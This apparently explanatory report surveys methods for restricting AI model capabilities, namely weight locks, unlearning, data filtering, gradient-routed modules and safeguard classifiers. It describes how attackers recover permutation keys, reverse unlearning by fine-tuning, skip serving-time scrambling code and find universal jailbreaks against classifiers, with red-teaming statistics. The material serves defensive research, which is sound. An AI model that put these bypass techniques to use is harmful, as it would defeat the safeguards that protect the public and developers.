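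They attacked four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The most effective attack treated the unknown permutation as a set of adjustable numbers and trained them until the locked model's answers resembled those of a working copy. It recovered at most 86% of the positions when the lock covered 256 neurons, and at most 38% when it covered 8,192. Attackers without a working copy did worse. Each attempt was limited to two hours on a single workstation, so the results are little guide to what an attacker with a large budget could do. The lock's design also mattered a great deal. When Li and colleagues replaced the shuffling with a simpler scheme that flips the signs of signals, the attack recovered the entire key of one model.

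Other scrambling schemes have failed. In *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026), researchers recovered a hidden permutation by comparing the scrambled weights with the public model the developer had started from. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) describes an attack on several related methods, after which the hidden weights were almost as useful to the attacker as the originals.

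A Tiered Language Model trained from scratch has no public original to compare it with, but its developer could create one by accident. The second stage of training changes only S, so anyone with copies from before and after that stage could see which weights had changed and identify the swappable units exactly. They would still have to work out the pairs.

El Feghali and colleagues acknowledge most of these gaps. They have no proof of security, and they warn that larger models may leak in new ways. They tested few attacks designed around the lock, and they list others still to try, including structured searches for the permutation and analysis of the model's internal activity. For now, the results support only the conclusion that, at small scale, a permutation key protected isolated facts against fairly simple attacks.

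### Removing the values instead of moving them

A developer can also remove sensitive weights from the file and give them to authorised users as the key. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free*, rank the neurons in each layer by the total size of their weights and set the top 5% to zero. Authorised users restore the model by putting the missing values back.

For a model with 1 billion parameters, a key containing 5% of the weights would take up about 100 megabytes at the usual precision, compared with some 17 kilobytes for a permutation key, which is a list of swaps. But the locked file doesn't contain the missing values in any order. Anyone can see where they belong, since those positions are set to zero.

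The method locks the whole model instead of one ability. Without the key, an image classifier's score on 100 categories fell from 81.4% to 1.2%, about what guessing would achieve, and a text classifier's score on four categories fell from 87.2% to 25.3%.

Wang and colleagues mainly wanted a lock that would survive updates. They tested three earlier methods by adapting the protected models to new image collections, and the models then reached 76% to 93% accuracy without a key. Their own method updates only the key's weights, so the rest of the file doesn't change and remains useless without the key. The developer can send out just the new key instead of the whole model.

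Wang and colleagues also tested an attacker who fine-tuned the locked model on a fifth of the training data. The model's accuracy reached at most 28.3%, 26.6% and 6.1% on three image collections, compared with about 93%, 91% and 89% for authorised users. All the models in the study were classifiers, which choose from fixed categories. They caution that the method may work less well on models that generate text, and they did not study attackers who exploit their rule for choosing the key.

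### Scrambling the model's internal signals

Another design leaves the weights in place and scrambles what passes through them. *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (Khan, 2025) adds code just before the model's output layer, which chooses the next token from a list of numbers called the hidden state. Without a valid key, the code shuffles these numbers, flips some of their signs and applies a series of reflections, so the output layer receives nonsense. A valid key makes the code undo the scrambling exactly.

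The server generates a new scramble for each request using a secret that it never sends to users, so an outsider can't learn one scramble and reverse it the next time. Khan also fine-tuned the models to answer normally when a prompt contained a key and to return a "blocked" marker when it didn't. In actual use, the service returns that marker without running the model.

Khan tested two models with about 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, giving them separate keys for general questions, coding and mathematics. The right key unlocked useful answers 91% to 96% of the time, and a wrong key did so no more than 10% of the time. The samples were very small, with 20 items for each main measure of quality. The extra code also made the models about 40% slower.

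Khan states that the protection depends on nobody bypassing the added code. The scrambling is a serving-time gate, even though it happens inside the model's computation. An intruder who copied the weights to another machine could leave out the scrambling code. The only remaining protection would then be the model's training to return the marker when a prompt has no key, which is a password lock that a little fine-tuning may remove.

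## Can a capability be confined to a removable part of the model?

In small models, a capability can largely be confined to a removable part. Researchers have trained models of up to 5 billion parameters so that much of what they learn about a subject is stored in a small module. Deleting the module leaves a model much like one that was never trained on the subject. But the tests measured how well the models predict text, and nobody has reported using the method in a commercial model.

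Deleting a module removes only the knowledge that training confined to it, not whatever also spread through the rest of the network.

### Hidden or gone?

After unlearning, a model may fail most questions about a subject and still have the knowledge in its weights. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, set a stricter standard for removal. Suppose a model has learned that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If unlearning has removed that fact, the weights should look no different from how they would have looked had the true answer been 1949. With Y as the answer, θ as the original weights and U as the unlearning process, the condition is

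I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another.

Deeb and Roger estimated this with an attack. They took facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the years of major events, and applied unlearning to all of them. They then fine-tuned the model on four-fifths of the facts and asked about the rest. Any that came back must have been in the weights all along. (El Feghali's group used the same logic when they fine-tuned on half of their invented biographies.)

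Working mainly with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, Deeb and Roger tried three kinds of unlearning: raising the model's error on the unwanted text, disrupting its internal activity on that text, and training it on wrong answers. The attacker then trained the model on 628 questions. For facts learned in pre-training, the attack recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy in every case, which shows that unlearning had hidden most of the information rather than removing it.

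Their results also suggest that testing unlearning on facts added by later fine-tuning may make it look more robust than it is. Tests of the permutation key may have the same problem, since El Feghali's group taught their model the biographies in a final training stage.

### Filtering as the standard

Researchers judge removal by comparing it with data filtering, because a model has no hidden knowledge of text it was never trained on. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* flagged any document with at least two terms from a list drawn from hazardous biology papers. The stricter version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pre-training collection. A gentler version sent some of the flagged documents to a classifier, which restored those it judged harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. The resulting 6.9-billion-parameter models resisted fine-tuning and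 did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects.

Filters can also work on single tokens. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that removing medical tokens did less harm to other abilities than removing whole documents, for the same loss of medical ability. Filtering had a greater effect on larger models. In their largest models, it multiplied the computation needed to learn medicine by 7,000.

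Filtering has two drawbacks for a developer who wants to control access. Each training run produces one model with a fixed set of abilities, so offering five combinations takes five runs. The filter also has to tell dangerous text from harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the *Deep Ignorance* classifier was set to catch 98% of hazardous documents, 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless. A looser filter would discard fewer harmless documents but miss more hazardous ones, and the model learns from whatever the filter misses.

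### Sending the learning to one place

Gradient routing keeps the restricted text in the training data but controls which weights learn from it. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) multiplied the gradients, which determine how each weight changes, by a mask that depends on the text's label. A mask value of 1 lets the update through and 0 blocks it, so only the chosen part of the network learns from the text, although the whole network still helps to predict it.

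Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 303 million parameters and routed a single word, "California", to one of the many numbers that pass between its layers. After training, that number was also associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, though they had not routed those words. They call this absorption. Their explanation is that training on labelled examples builds features in the chosen region that also help predict related unlabelled text, which reduces the errors on that text and so weakens the training signal that would build the same features elsewhere in the network.

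Absorption could make up for missing labels. The group trained a model with 28 million parameters on children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned trees, forests or woodlands. They added extra neurons, routed the woodland stories to them, deleted the neurons and briefly retrained the model on other stories to repair the damage. When some of the woodland stories had no label, this left the model worse at woodland stories than filtering the training data did. However, the more text they routed, the worse the model became at everything else.

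In a larger test, deletion removed some of a model's knowledge of virology but did much greater general damage, which the researchers then had to repair. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens, including "virus" and "vaccine", to a small set of neurons in a model with 700 million parameters. Deleting those neurons raised the model's error by 1.69 on hazardous biology papers and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. After they repaired the model with ordinary text and then fine-tuned it on two of the papers, its error was 0.18 above the original level on the papers and 0.03 above it on web text.

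### Learning from badly labelled text

Selective gradient masking (SGTM), the method that Shilov and colleagues published in December 2025, blocks updates to the weights themselves. The earlier method blocked signals on their way back through the network, which disturbed other updates and still let some shared weights learn from the restricted text. SGTM divides the weights into a general part and a removable part, and follows these rules:

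| Text | Weights that help to predict it | Weights that learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as restricted | All | Removable part |
| Confidently labelled as general | General part | General part |
| Uncertain or unlabelled | All | All |

Training on some text without the removable part teaches the model to manage when that part is gone.

Shilov and colleagues tested the effect of missing labels by training a 64-million-parameter model on English and Spanish stories, then deleting the part of the model meant to hold Spanish. In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, had no label. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens. They define leakage as this equivalent number of tokens divided by the number of unlabeled Spanish tokens, here about 0.007. Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because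 the model learns normally from all the text the filter missed. SGTM's leakage in this model stayed at or below 0.02 when up to 40% of the Spanish lacked labels. It was lower in larger models, though even the largest was tiny.

For a more realistic test, they trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. The labels came from Wikipedia's topic classifier, so articles on other subjects could still contain biology. They then fine-tuned the model on a mixture of biology and other articles until its error on biology matched that of a model trained on everything.

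| Method | Fine-tuning steps to recover biology | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning after training (RMU) | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and earth science | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

SGTM matched the stricter filter while retaining more knowledge of neighbouring subjects. It made training less efficient, reducing general knowledge by as much as training with about 5% less computation would.

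A removable part is useful for access control only if the model is good at the subject while the part is in place. Before the deletion, SGTM's model was only as good at biology as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the computation. When Shilov and colleagues enlarged the removable part and let biology text update some shared weights, that figure rose to 70%, but the deletion then removed less of the model's biology ability. The same trade-off arose in the later work on modules.

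### How GRAM trains and serves its modules

Roland and colleagues call their method gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM). In each layer of a transformer, the neurons that process each word separately form a block called an MLP. GRAM keeps a large core MLP and adds a small one for each restricted subject. If h is the signal that enters the block, the output is

core(h) + m₁ · module₁(h) + m₂ · module₂(h) + …

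where each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. The core MLP is always on. Training proceeds in batches, each with a subject label:

1. For a batch of virology text, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. The module always learns from the errors. The core weights, which include the attention heads and everything else outside the modules, learn from them with a probability called the auxiliary spread.
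2. For a batch of general text, the core predicts and learns. With a probability called the core robustness, one module chosen at random is also on and learns too, so that the model gets used to working with or without its modules.
3. Modules that are off contribute nothing and don't change.

A third setting, the auxiliary factor, determines how often batches from a restricted subject appear. At a factor of 3, virology text appears three times as often as it otherwise would, and general text appears less often to compensate.

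In the main experiment, the general weights learned from about half of the virology batches, because the auxiliary spread was 0.5. Anthropic simplifies when it describes these weights as frozen while the model learns from virology text.

The developer switches on the modules for the subjects each user is allowed to access. The resulting set of abilities is the user's capability profile. One training run with four modules yields 2⁴ = 16 possible profiles. The developer can also switch a module partly on, using a setting between 0 (off) and 1 (fully on). In tests, ability in the module's subject rose smoothly with the setting, and performance on general text stayed level.

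### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues express their results as compute ratios. They first train an ordinary model, the baseline, on all the text. They record its error on each subject during training and fit a curve giving the error after s steps:

L(s) = A · (s + s₀)^(−α)

They fit the constants A, s₀ and α separately for each subject. Inverting the curve gives L⁻¹, the number of steps the baseline needed to reach a given error. Then

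compute ratio = L⁻¹(error of the model being tested) / L⁻¹(final error of the baseline)

In an invented example, A = 12.62, s₀ = 0, α = 0.2 and the baseline trains for 10,000 steps. Its final error is 12.62 × 10,000^(−0.2), or about 2.0. If a model without its virology module has an error of 2.2, the baseline reached that error after (12.62 / 2.2)⁵ steps, or about 6,210, so the compute ratio is 0.62.

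This ratio is best compared with that of a filtered model, not read as the share of virology ability that the model keeps. Even a model that has never read a virology paper can predict much of one, because much of the text is ordinary English, so the baseline is well above zero.

### Children's stories and dual-use subjects

The first experiment used 2 million synthetic children's stories on 48 topics and models with 26 million parameters. Four topics, including alien encounters and deadlines, had their own modules. For comparison, Roland and colleagues trained five models on filtered data, one without any of the four topics and four that each kept one of them. They also tried MaxEnt, an unlearning method that makes a finished model's predictions on unwanted text as uncertain as possible, and LoRA adapters trained on top of a model trained only on the other 44 topics. For the last column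 of the table, they fine-tuned each model on 128 short passages from each removed topic.

| Method | General topics | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM's results were very close to filtering's in every column. Fine-tuning brought MaxEnt almost back to the baseline, which fits Deeb and Roger's finding that unlearning mostly hides information. LoRA's low figures for removed topics partly reflect a weaker model, since it also did worse on general topics.

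Given a story opening in which a boy called Samuel hears a strange whirring outside his home before dawn, the GRAM model with its alien module wrote about a small glowing alien. Without the module, it wrote about tiny robots working in the fields.

In these small models, raising the auxiliary spread also made the modules more capable but the removal less clean. As the spread went from 0 to 1, the ratio rose from 0.69 to 0.89 on removed topics and from 0.88 to 1.04 on topics kept. The core robustness setting needs a middle value. At 0, general performance fell from 0.98 to 0.87 when a module was on, and at 1 the core became so dependent on the modules that it scored only 0.79 without them.

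The second experiment used real text and models with 800 million parameters. The general text was 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers. The four restricted subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, and code in Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for specialised code. Each subject had about 40 million tokens of text, and each module had 49 million parameters.

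GRAM's results were again close to filtering's on general text, kept subjects and removed subjects, and it needed a fifth as much training to cover five profiles. For each removed subject, the attacker could train on 512 passages, half a million tokens in total, up to 200 times. GRAM resisted this attack about as well as filtering did, while MaxEnt lost most of its effect.

### Are adapters enough?

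LoRA adapters did about as well as GRAM in the main tests on dual-use text, and they are simpler. The developer trains one model on general text only, then adds an adapter for each restricted subject. If the text is labeled correctly, the shared weights were never trained on restricted text, so deleting an adapter completely removes what the model learned from that subject's restricted text.

The module's design seems to matter little. In models with 100 million parameters, Roland and colleagues also built GRAM with LoRA-style modules, and adapters from small MLPs. The results depended on how they trained the module and hardly at all on its design.

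GRAM did have an advantage over LoRA when several modules were on at once. Its virology performance was the same with all four modules on as with the virology module alone, although training never turned on more than one at a time. LoRA did worse on every subject when its four adapters were added together. The difference would matter to a laboratory that needs both virology and cybersecurity, but a developer using LoRA could train a separate adapter for each common combination.

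The experiment may also have favored LoRA. The restricted text was about 1% of the total, and the models trained on it only once. Adapters have limited capacity, so they might compare less well if a subject needed far more training.

### When half the labels are missing

The clearest case for GRAM comes from an experiment on 400-million-parameter models in which Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half the training text. Filtering and LoRA had to treat the unlabelled half as general text, so their shared weights learned from the restricted material in it. GRAM kept every module on for unlabelled batches and updated all the weights.

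With all the restricted modules off, GRAM's average ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60, against 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. GRAM's lower ratio is probably due to absorption. Once labelled papers have made the virology module good at virology, unlabelled virology papers mostly train that module further. On general text, GRAM scored 0.96 and filtering 0.99.

To get good results in this setting, the team had to shrink each module from 10% of the size of the baseline's MLP to 1.25%. The missing labels were also unrelated to content, whereas a real classifier tends to miss particular kinds of text, such as an attack technique in the middle of an ordinary programming tutorial. Roland and colleagues list such non-random errors as an open question. Cloud's results with "California" suggest that absorption can extend somewhat beyond the labelled examples, but they don't show how far.

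### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

In the third experiment, Roland and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, using more text for the larger ones. They kept virology and removed the other three subjects. GRAM and LoRA stayed close to filtering at every size, and for all three methods the ratio on removed subjects fell as the models grew. The team's explanation is that small models mainly learn general English from any text, while large ones also learn subject-specific content, which filtered models have no opportunity to learn.

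The ratio compares each model with a baseline of the same size. Roland and colleagues note that, in absolute terms, the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones. A falling ratio therefore doesn't mean that a large model with its modules off is safer than a small one.

Larger models also appeared to resist fine-tuning better, but the attack used half a million tokens at every model size. That was about 22% of the smallest model's training text on each restricted subject and 0.2% of the largest's, so part of the improvement reflects a weaker attack, as the team acknowledges. A better test would increase the attacker's text along with the model's.

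GRAM did better than expected on virology at 5 billion parameters. The team had changed how it combined updates from small batches. In the old version, updates meant for the core had diluted those meant for the modules. In a check at 200 million parameters, the change raised GRAM's ratio on kept subjects from 0.75 to 1.11 and barely changed its ratio on removed subjects. The two largest sizes had only one run each, so the trend is better evidence than any single figure.

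### Millions of small compartments

GRAM needs a module for each subject, which would be impractical for a developer who might have to remove any one of several million documents. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) developed a method for that problem at about the same time, described in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*. Each layer of their model has 500 shared neurons and a pool of 8,000 others. Each source, such as a Wikipedia article, uses all the shared neurons and a fixed set of 100 from the pool. A random-number generator picks the set based on the article's title, so the developer doesn't need to store a list of which neurons each source uses.

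The shared neurons can learn an article's facts, but they also receive updates from every other article, which interfere with a fact that appears only once. The article's own 100 neurons get much less interference, so they learn the fact first. Once they have, further training on the fact does little to change the shared neurons.

Ghosal and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion parameters on about 6 million Wikipedia articles. When they switched off the neurons assigned to an article, the model lost most of the facts found only there but kept facts that also appeared elsewhere. The result was similar to retraining the model without the article. Two unlearning methods damaged both kinds of fact at about the same rate.

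They also trained a model on web text and the seven Harry Potter books, assigning the books to one set of neurons. With those neurons turned off, the model relearned the books at the same pace as a model that had never seen them. Prompts found by automated search also extracted no more of the text from it than from the model that had never seen the books. By contrast, fine-tuning reversed an ordinary unlearning method within 10 steps.

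Removing a dual-use subject depends heavily on choosing the right sources before training. The articles' sets overlap, so permanently deleting one article's neurons removes an average of 1.25 of the 100 neurons that any other article uses. Deleting one set is harmless, but deleting 55 unrelated sets would remove about half of the pool. A developer who wanted to remove all of virology would have to treat it as one source from the start, as Ghosal's group did with the books. Ghosal's group leaves open how to handle requests that don't match a source.

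Roland and colleagues suggest that GRAM may isolate subjects better because it limits what the shared weights learn from restricted text. Neither group has compared the two methods directly.

### What the tests leave out

All the GRAM results measure errors in predicting text. Lower error usually goes with better performance on real tasks, but a small rise in error could mean either a large or a trivial loss of skill. Shilov's models were too small for tests of dangerous knowledge to mean much. *Deep Ignorance* used a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, which is somewhat closer to measuring dangerous capability.

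The models had also only been pre-trained. Developers then train a commercial model to follow instructions and train it further on scored attempts, which could strengthen or weaken the separation. If that later training included security problems, for example, the core might learn what pre-training had kept in the module. Ghosal's group leaves the same question open. Anthropic isn't sure it will ever use GRAM in its products, and Roland and colleagues warn that large developers may prefer to avoid the complexity the method would add.

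A deeper problem is that some capabilities are entangled. Cloud and colleagues point out that general biology includes much of what someone would need to make a biological weapon, so a filter broad enough to prevent that misuse could leave a model useless for biology. They hope routing can remove a narrower set of abilities, but they accept that removing one ability may unavoidably damage another that depends on it.

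The choice of text in the GRAM experiment probably made separation easier. The cybersecurity module was trained on research papers about security, cryptography, networks and operating systems, while the core was trained on 2.4 billion tokens of ordinary code. Deleting the module would remove knowledge from those papers, but finding flaws in software also depends on understanding code, which the core would still be able to do. Virology may be easier to isolate because it has its own vocabulary and literature.

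### Could a strong model work it out again?

A model may be able to use knowledge that its weights don't contain. *Deep Ignorance* found that filtered models could still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt, for instance by a search tool. Adding circuit breaking helped, but none of the defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied such information in the prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to have the same weakness.

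When Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues posted a summary of GRAM on the forum LessWrong, a reader asked whether GRAM would still be useful once models could keep learning and rederive whatever was missing. One of the team replied that the question applies equally to data filtering. They said both would still help because a user who fed a model large amounts of virology would have to pay for the computation, and a company running the model on its own machines could notice the material and step in before the model gave dangerous instructions.

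This is a good answer for material that the user supplies, although it relies partly on monitoring, which is a serving-time gate. It is less convincing when a model infers the missing knowledge from general science, because there may be no suspicious input to detect. Ghosal and colleagues found a modest version of such inference in their Wikipedia experiment. Some facts appeared in only one article, but a model retrained without that article still got them right, apparently by inferring them from related articles and general knowledge.

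## How well do classifiers gate a capability at serving time?

Safeguard classifiers stop most attempts to get dangerous help from a hosted model, and they now take little compute to run. The best published system, which filters questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, flagged only one in 2,000 requests in ordinary traffic. But skilled attackers have beaten earlier versions, and the broader filters that Anthropic put on its most capable models in 2026 also blocked a lot of legitimate work in cybersecurity and biology.

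The filters leave the model's capabilities intact. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 5.5 attempted ten simulated cyber operations five times each. With the standard filters on, all 50 attempts ended at the first prompt. With the looser filters Anthropic gives approved penetration testers, it completed 34 of the 50.

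### One request through the filters

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a system built at Anthropic that screens both questions and answers. When a user asks the hosted model about a toxin, for example, a separate language model first scores how harmful the question looks. If the score is above a threshold, the service refuses. Otherwise the main model starts its answer, and another classifier updates its own score with each new token. The service cuts the answer off if that score gets too high. The user may have read the beginning by then, so the classifier has to predict from the first part whether the whole answer will be harmful.

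Checking the question and the answer separately could miss attacks. A harmful request could be hard to recognise when an attacker scattered it through harmless material, and a disguised answer might make sense only alongside the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two filters with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it.

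They also added a probe, a simple formula that scores the model's internal activity. As the model processes each token, every layer produces a list of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

score = w · activations + b

Here w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The model already computes the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with some 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

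Their final system works in two steps:

1. The probe scores every exchange while the model is writing. About 94.5% of traffic goes no further.
2. A classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, reads the other 5.5%. The service blocks an exchange if 0.55 × the probe's score + 0.45 × the classifier's score is above the threshold.

An oversensitive probe is acceptable because it only sends exchanges for a second look. The system flagged about one in 110 of the exchanges that the probe sent for review.

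Content other than the user's messages can trigger a filter. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, the checks on Claude Fable 5 cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories.

### Block, reroute or record

The simplest response to a flagged request is to refuse it. Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, usually reroutes the request to a weaker model instead. Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers with fewer safeguards to selected partners.

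The service sends flagged biology questions to Claude Opus 5 and requests for offensive cyber techniques to the older Opus 4.8. It tells the user about the switch and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back, and the old request may then trigger the filter again. If the user turns rerouting off, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead. Developers who use Fable 5 through Anthropic's API have to set up rerouting themselves.

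Rerouting makes false alarms less disruptive, because an honest user still gets an answer. But it is safe only if the weaker model can't do the dangerous task either. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported at the launch that Opus 4.8 lacked the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. The Opus models also have their own filters, which may block the rerouted request.

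Attackers can learn from a visible switch which wordings fail. Partly for this reason, Anthropic charges for some requests, including biology requests, that it refuses before the model has written anything. This makes it more expensive to find the filter's boundary by trial and error.

Logs let a company look for misuse afterwards, when speed matters less. In a 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic described using more powerful classifiers offline to look for jailbreaks, prompting techniques that get around a model's safeguards. This requires keeping the conversations. When it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to deal with malicious activity, according to *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI article.

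### Training a filter from written rules

Sharma and colleagues trained their classifiers mostly on invented conversations, which they produced as follows:

1. They wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, it permitted explaining high-school chemistry and forbade explaining how to purify restricted chemicals.
2. A language model without refusal training wrote questions and answers for each category.
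3. Other programs translated and reworded these examples or combined them with known jailbreaks, and a language model invented new attacks.
4. The team fine-tuned the classifiers on the labelled results, along with a large pool of ordinary harmless requests.

The permitted categories help the classifier learn to distinguish questions about household chemicals from questions about weapons. To change what the classifier blocks, the developer can rewrite the rules and generate new examples.

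Labels are a problem for a classifier that has to act in the middle of an answer, because each label applies to a whole exchange. A harmful answer and a harmless one may begin with the same innocent paragraph. If training treats every token equally, it pushes the score for that paragraph towards the middle, although nothing in it is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues dealt with this by averaging the probe's scores over 16 tokens and giving the highest averages the most influence on training. The weight for token t is

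weight(t) = exp(z(t)/τ) / Σ exp(z(s)/τ)

where z(t) is the average score at that token, the sum runs over all the tokens s in the exchange, and τ is a setting that the team fixed at 1. A token with an average score of 3 therefore counts about 20 times as much as one with a score of 0. The innocent paragraph has little effect on training, while a confident false alarm in a harmless answer brings a heavy penalty.

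### What thousands of hours of attacks found

Both teams had people attack their systems to find weaknesses, which is called red-teaming. They looked mainly for universal jailbreaks, techniques that work on most questions in a subject. These would be especially useful to an amateur, who might need help with many steps and couldn't tell a good answer from a bad one.

In the 2025 test, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to get answers to ten weapons-related questions and offered up to $15,000 for a successful technique. They estimate that about 183 people actively took part and spent more than 3,000 hours on it. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions. One appeared to, but a fault in the service had let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer.

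That prototype, which faced the 3,000 hours of human attacks, refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for real use. The team then built a lighter system, with new rules about chemical weapons, and tested it with automated attacks instead. Under 5% of these attacks succeeded, compared with 86% when the model had only its own refusal training. The lighter system refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

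Red-teamers did later find universal jailbreaks for the same two-filter design. The table shows results from Cunningham and colleagues, who called an attack high-risk if it got useful answers to more than five of eight questions. The last column gives each filter set's running cost as a percentage of the first set's.

| Filters | Attempts | High-risk attacks found | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative cost |
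|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate question and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Four of the 13 attacks on the oldest design worked on all eight questions, and they took an average of 27 hours to find. Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system without finding an attack that worked on all eight.

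The fall in cost is large and convincing, but the evidence for better protection is weaker because so few attacks succeeded. At the oldest design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced between three and four high-risk attacks on average, and there would be about a 12% chance of seeing one or none. Tests with paid volunteers also don't show what the best attackers can do. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the third system in the table, but experts outside the programme did, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

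The relative costs also don't directly measure what a company spends. Observer's *Dario Amodei Warns of A.I.’s Direst Risks* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive as saying that classifiers accounted for close to 5% of the total cost of running some of its models.

All these tests used fixed questions about weapons, asked in a chat window. There is less detailed evidence about the filters on Fable 5, which also have to monitor long programming tasks. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reported that more than 1,000 hours of testing before launch had produced no universal jailbreak.

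### How many honest users does a filter block?

If malicious requests are rare, even a very accurate filter will block mostly honest people. In a hypothetical example, a service receives ten million requests a day, and one in 100,000 is malicious. Its filter catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the honest ones.

malicious requests = 10,000,000 / 100,000 = 100

malicious requests caught = 0.95 × 100 = 95

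honest requests blocked = 0.001 × 9,999,900 ≈ 10,000

honest requests blocked for each malicious one caught = 10,000 / 95 ≈ 105

If each request comes from a different person, the filter blocks about 105 honest users for every malicious request it catches. Catching all 100 malicious requests would only improve the ratio to 100 to one, whereas halving the false-positive rate would halve it. The ratio would be 400 to one at a false-positive rate of 0.38%, the extra refusals in the 2025 system, and about 53 to one at 0.05%, the rate at which the 2026 system flagged traffic.

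One flag is therefore poor evidence against a user. Several flags are stronger evidence, but only if the filter's mistakes are spread evenly across users. Someone who sends 20 ordinary requests a day would trigger this filter by accident about once every 50 days, so five flags in an afternoon would look suspicious. But a virologist might trigger it five times in an afternoon through normal work. Sharma and colleagues found that their filter's extra refusals were more noticeable on chemistry questions, and the 2026 probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than a separate classifier did.

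### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

Anthropic sets its filters to catch some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this a safety margin. A wider margin catches more of the dangerous requests near the boundary but also blocks more honest users. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that Fable 5's margin was much larger than any earlier model's.

In a later post, Anthropic divided cyber work into four categories:

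| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, block a large fraction |
| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, analysing logs | Allow, apart from false alarms |

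Much of the high-risk category is routine work for security professionals. Anthropic expects to keep blocking such work on Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit access to people it knows are trustworthy.

Other generally available Claude models have similar restrictions. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes their safeguards as conservative and blocking most cyber work, although customers can still use the models to review code, fix known problems and look for flaws in their own source code.

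The biology filter was broader still, blocking almost all biology questions when Fable 5 came out, because Anthropic judged that the model could give real help to someone making a biological weapon and the company did not yet have a more precise filter. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) argues that waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. In August the company rewrote the rules in more detail and retrained the classifier, which cut biology-related rerouting by about 85% in its own tests. People could then ask about symptoms or laboratory results, but the filter still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, which left Fable 5 unsuitable for professional biology research.

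Before this change, Fable 5's safeguards activated in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% of requests that the weapons filter flagged, since a session can include many requests. Still, a filter for a narrow set of weapons questions can leave nearly all users unaffected, while a filter for all advanced biology or hacking has to block many requests from biologists and security professionals.

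### Determined users

Some users will find a way past the filters. Anthropic thinks that probably no model can be made fully resistant to jailbreaks, and it aims to keep the successful ones narrow or hard to find.

Fable 5 went on sale on 9 June, and within days researchers at Amazon reported a way to make it identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order required Anthropic to deny access to foreign nationals. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

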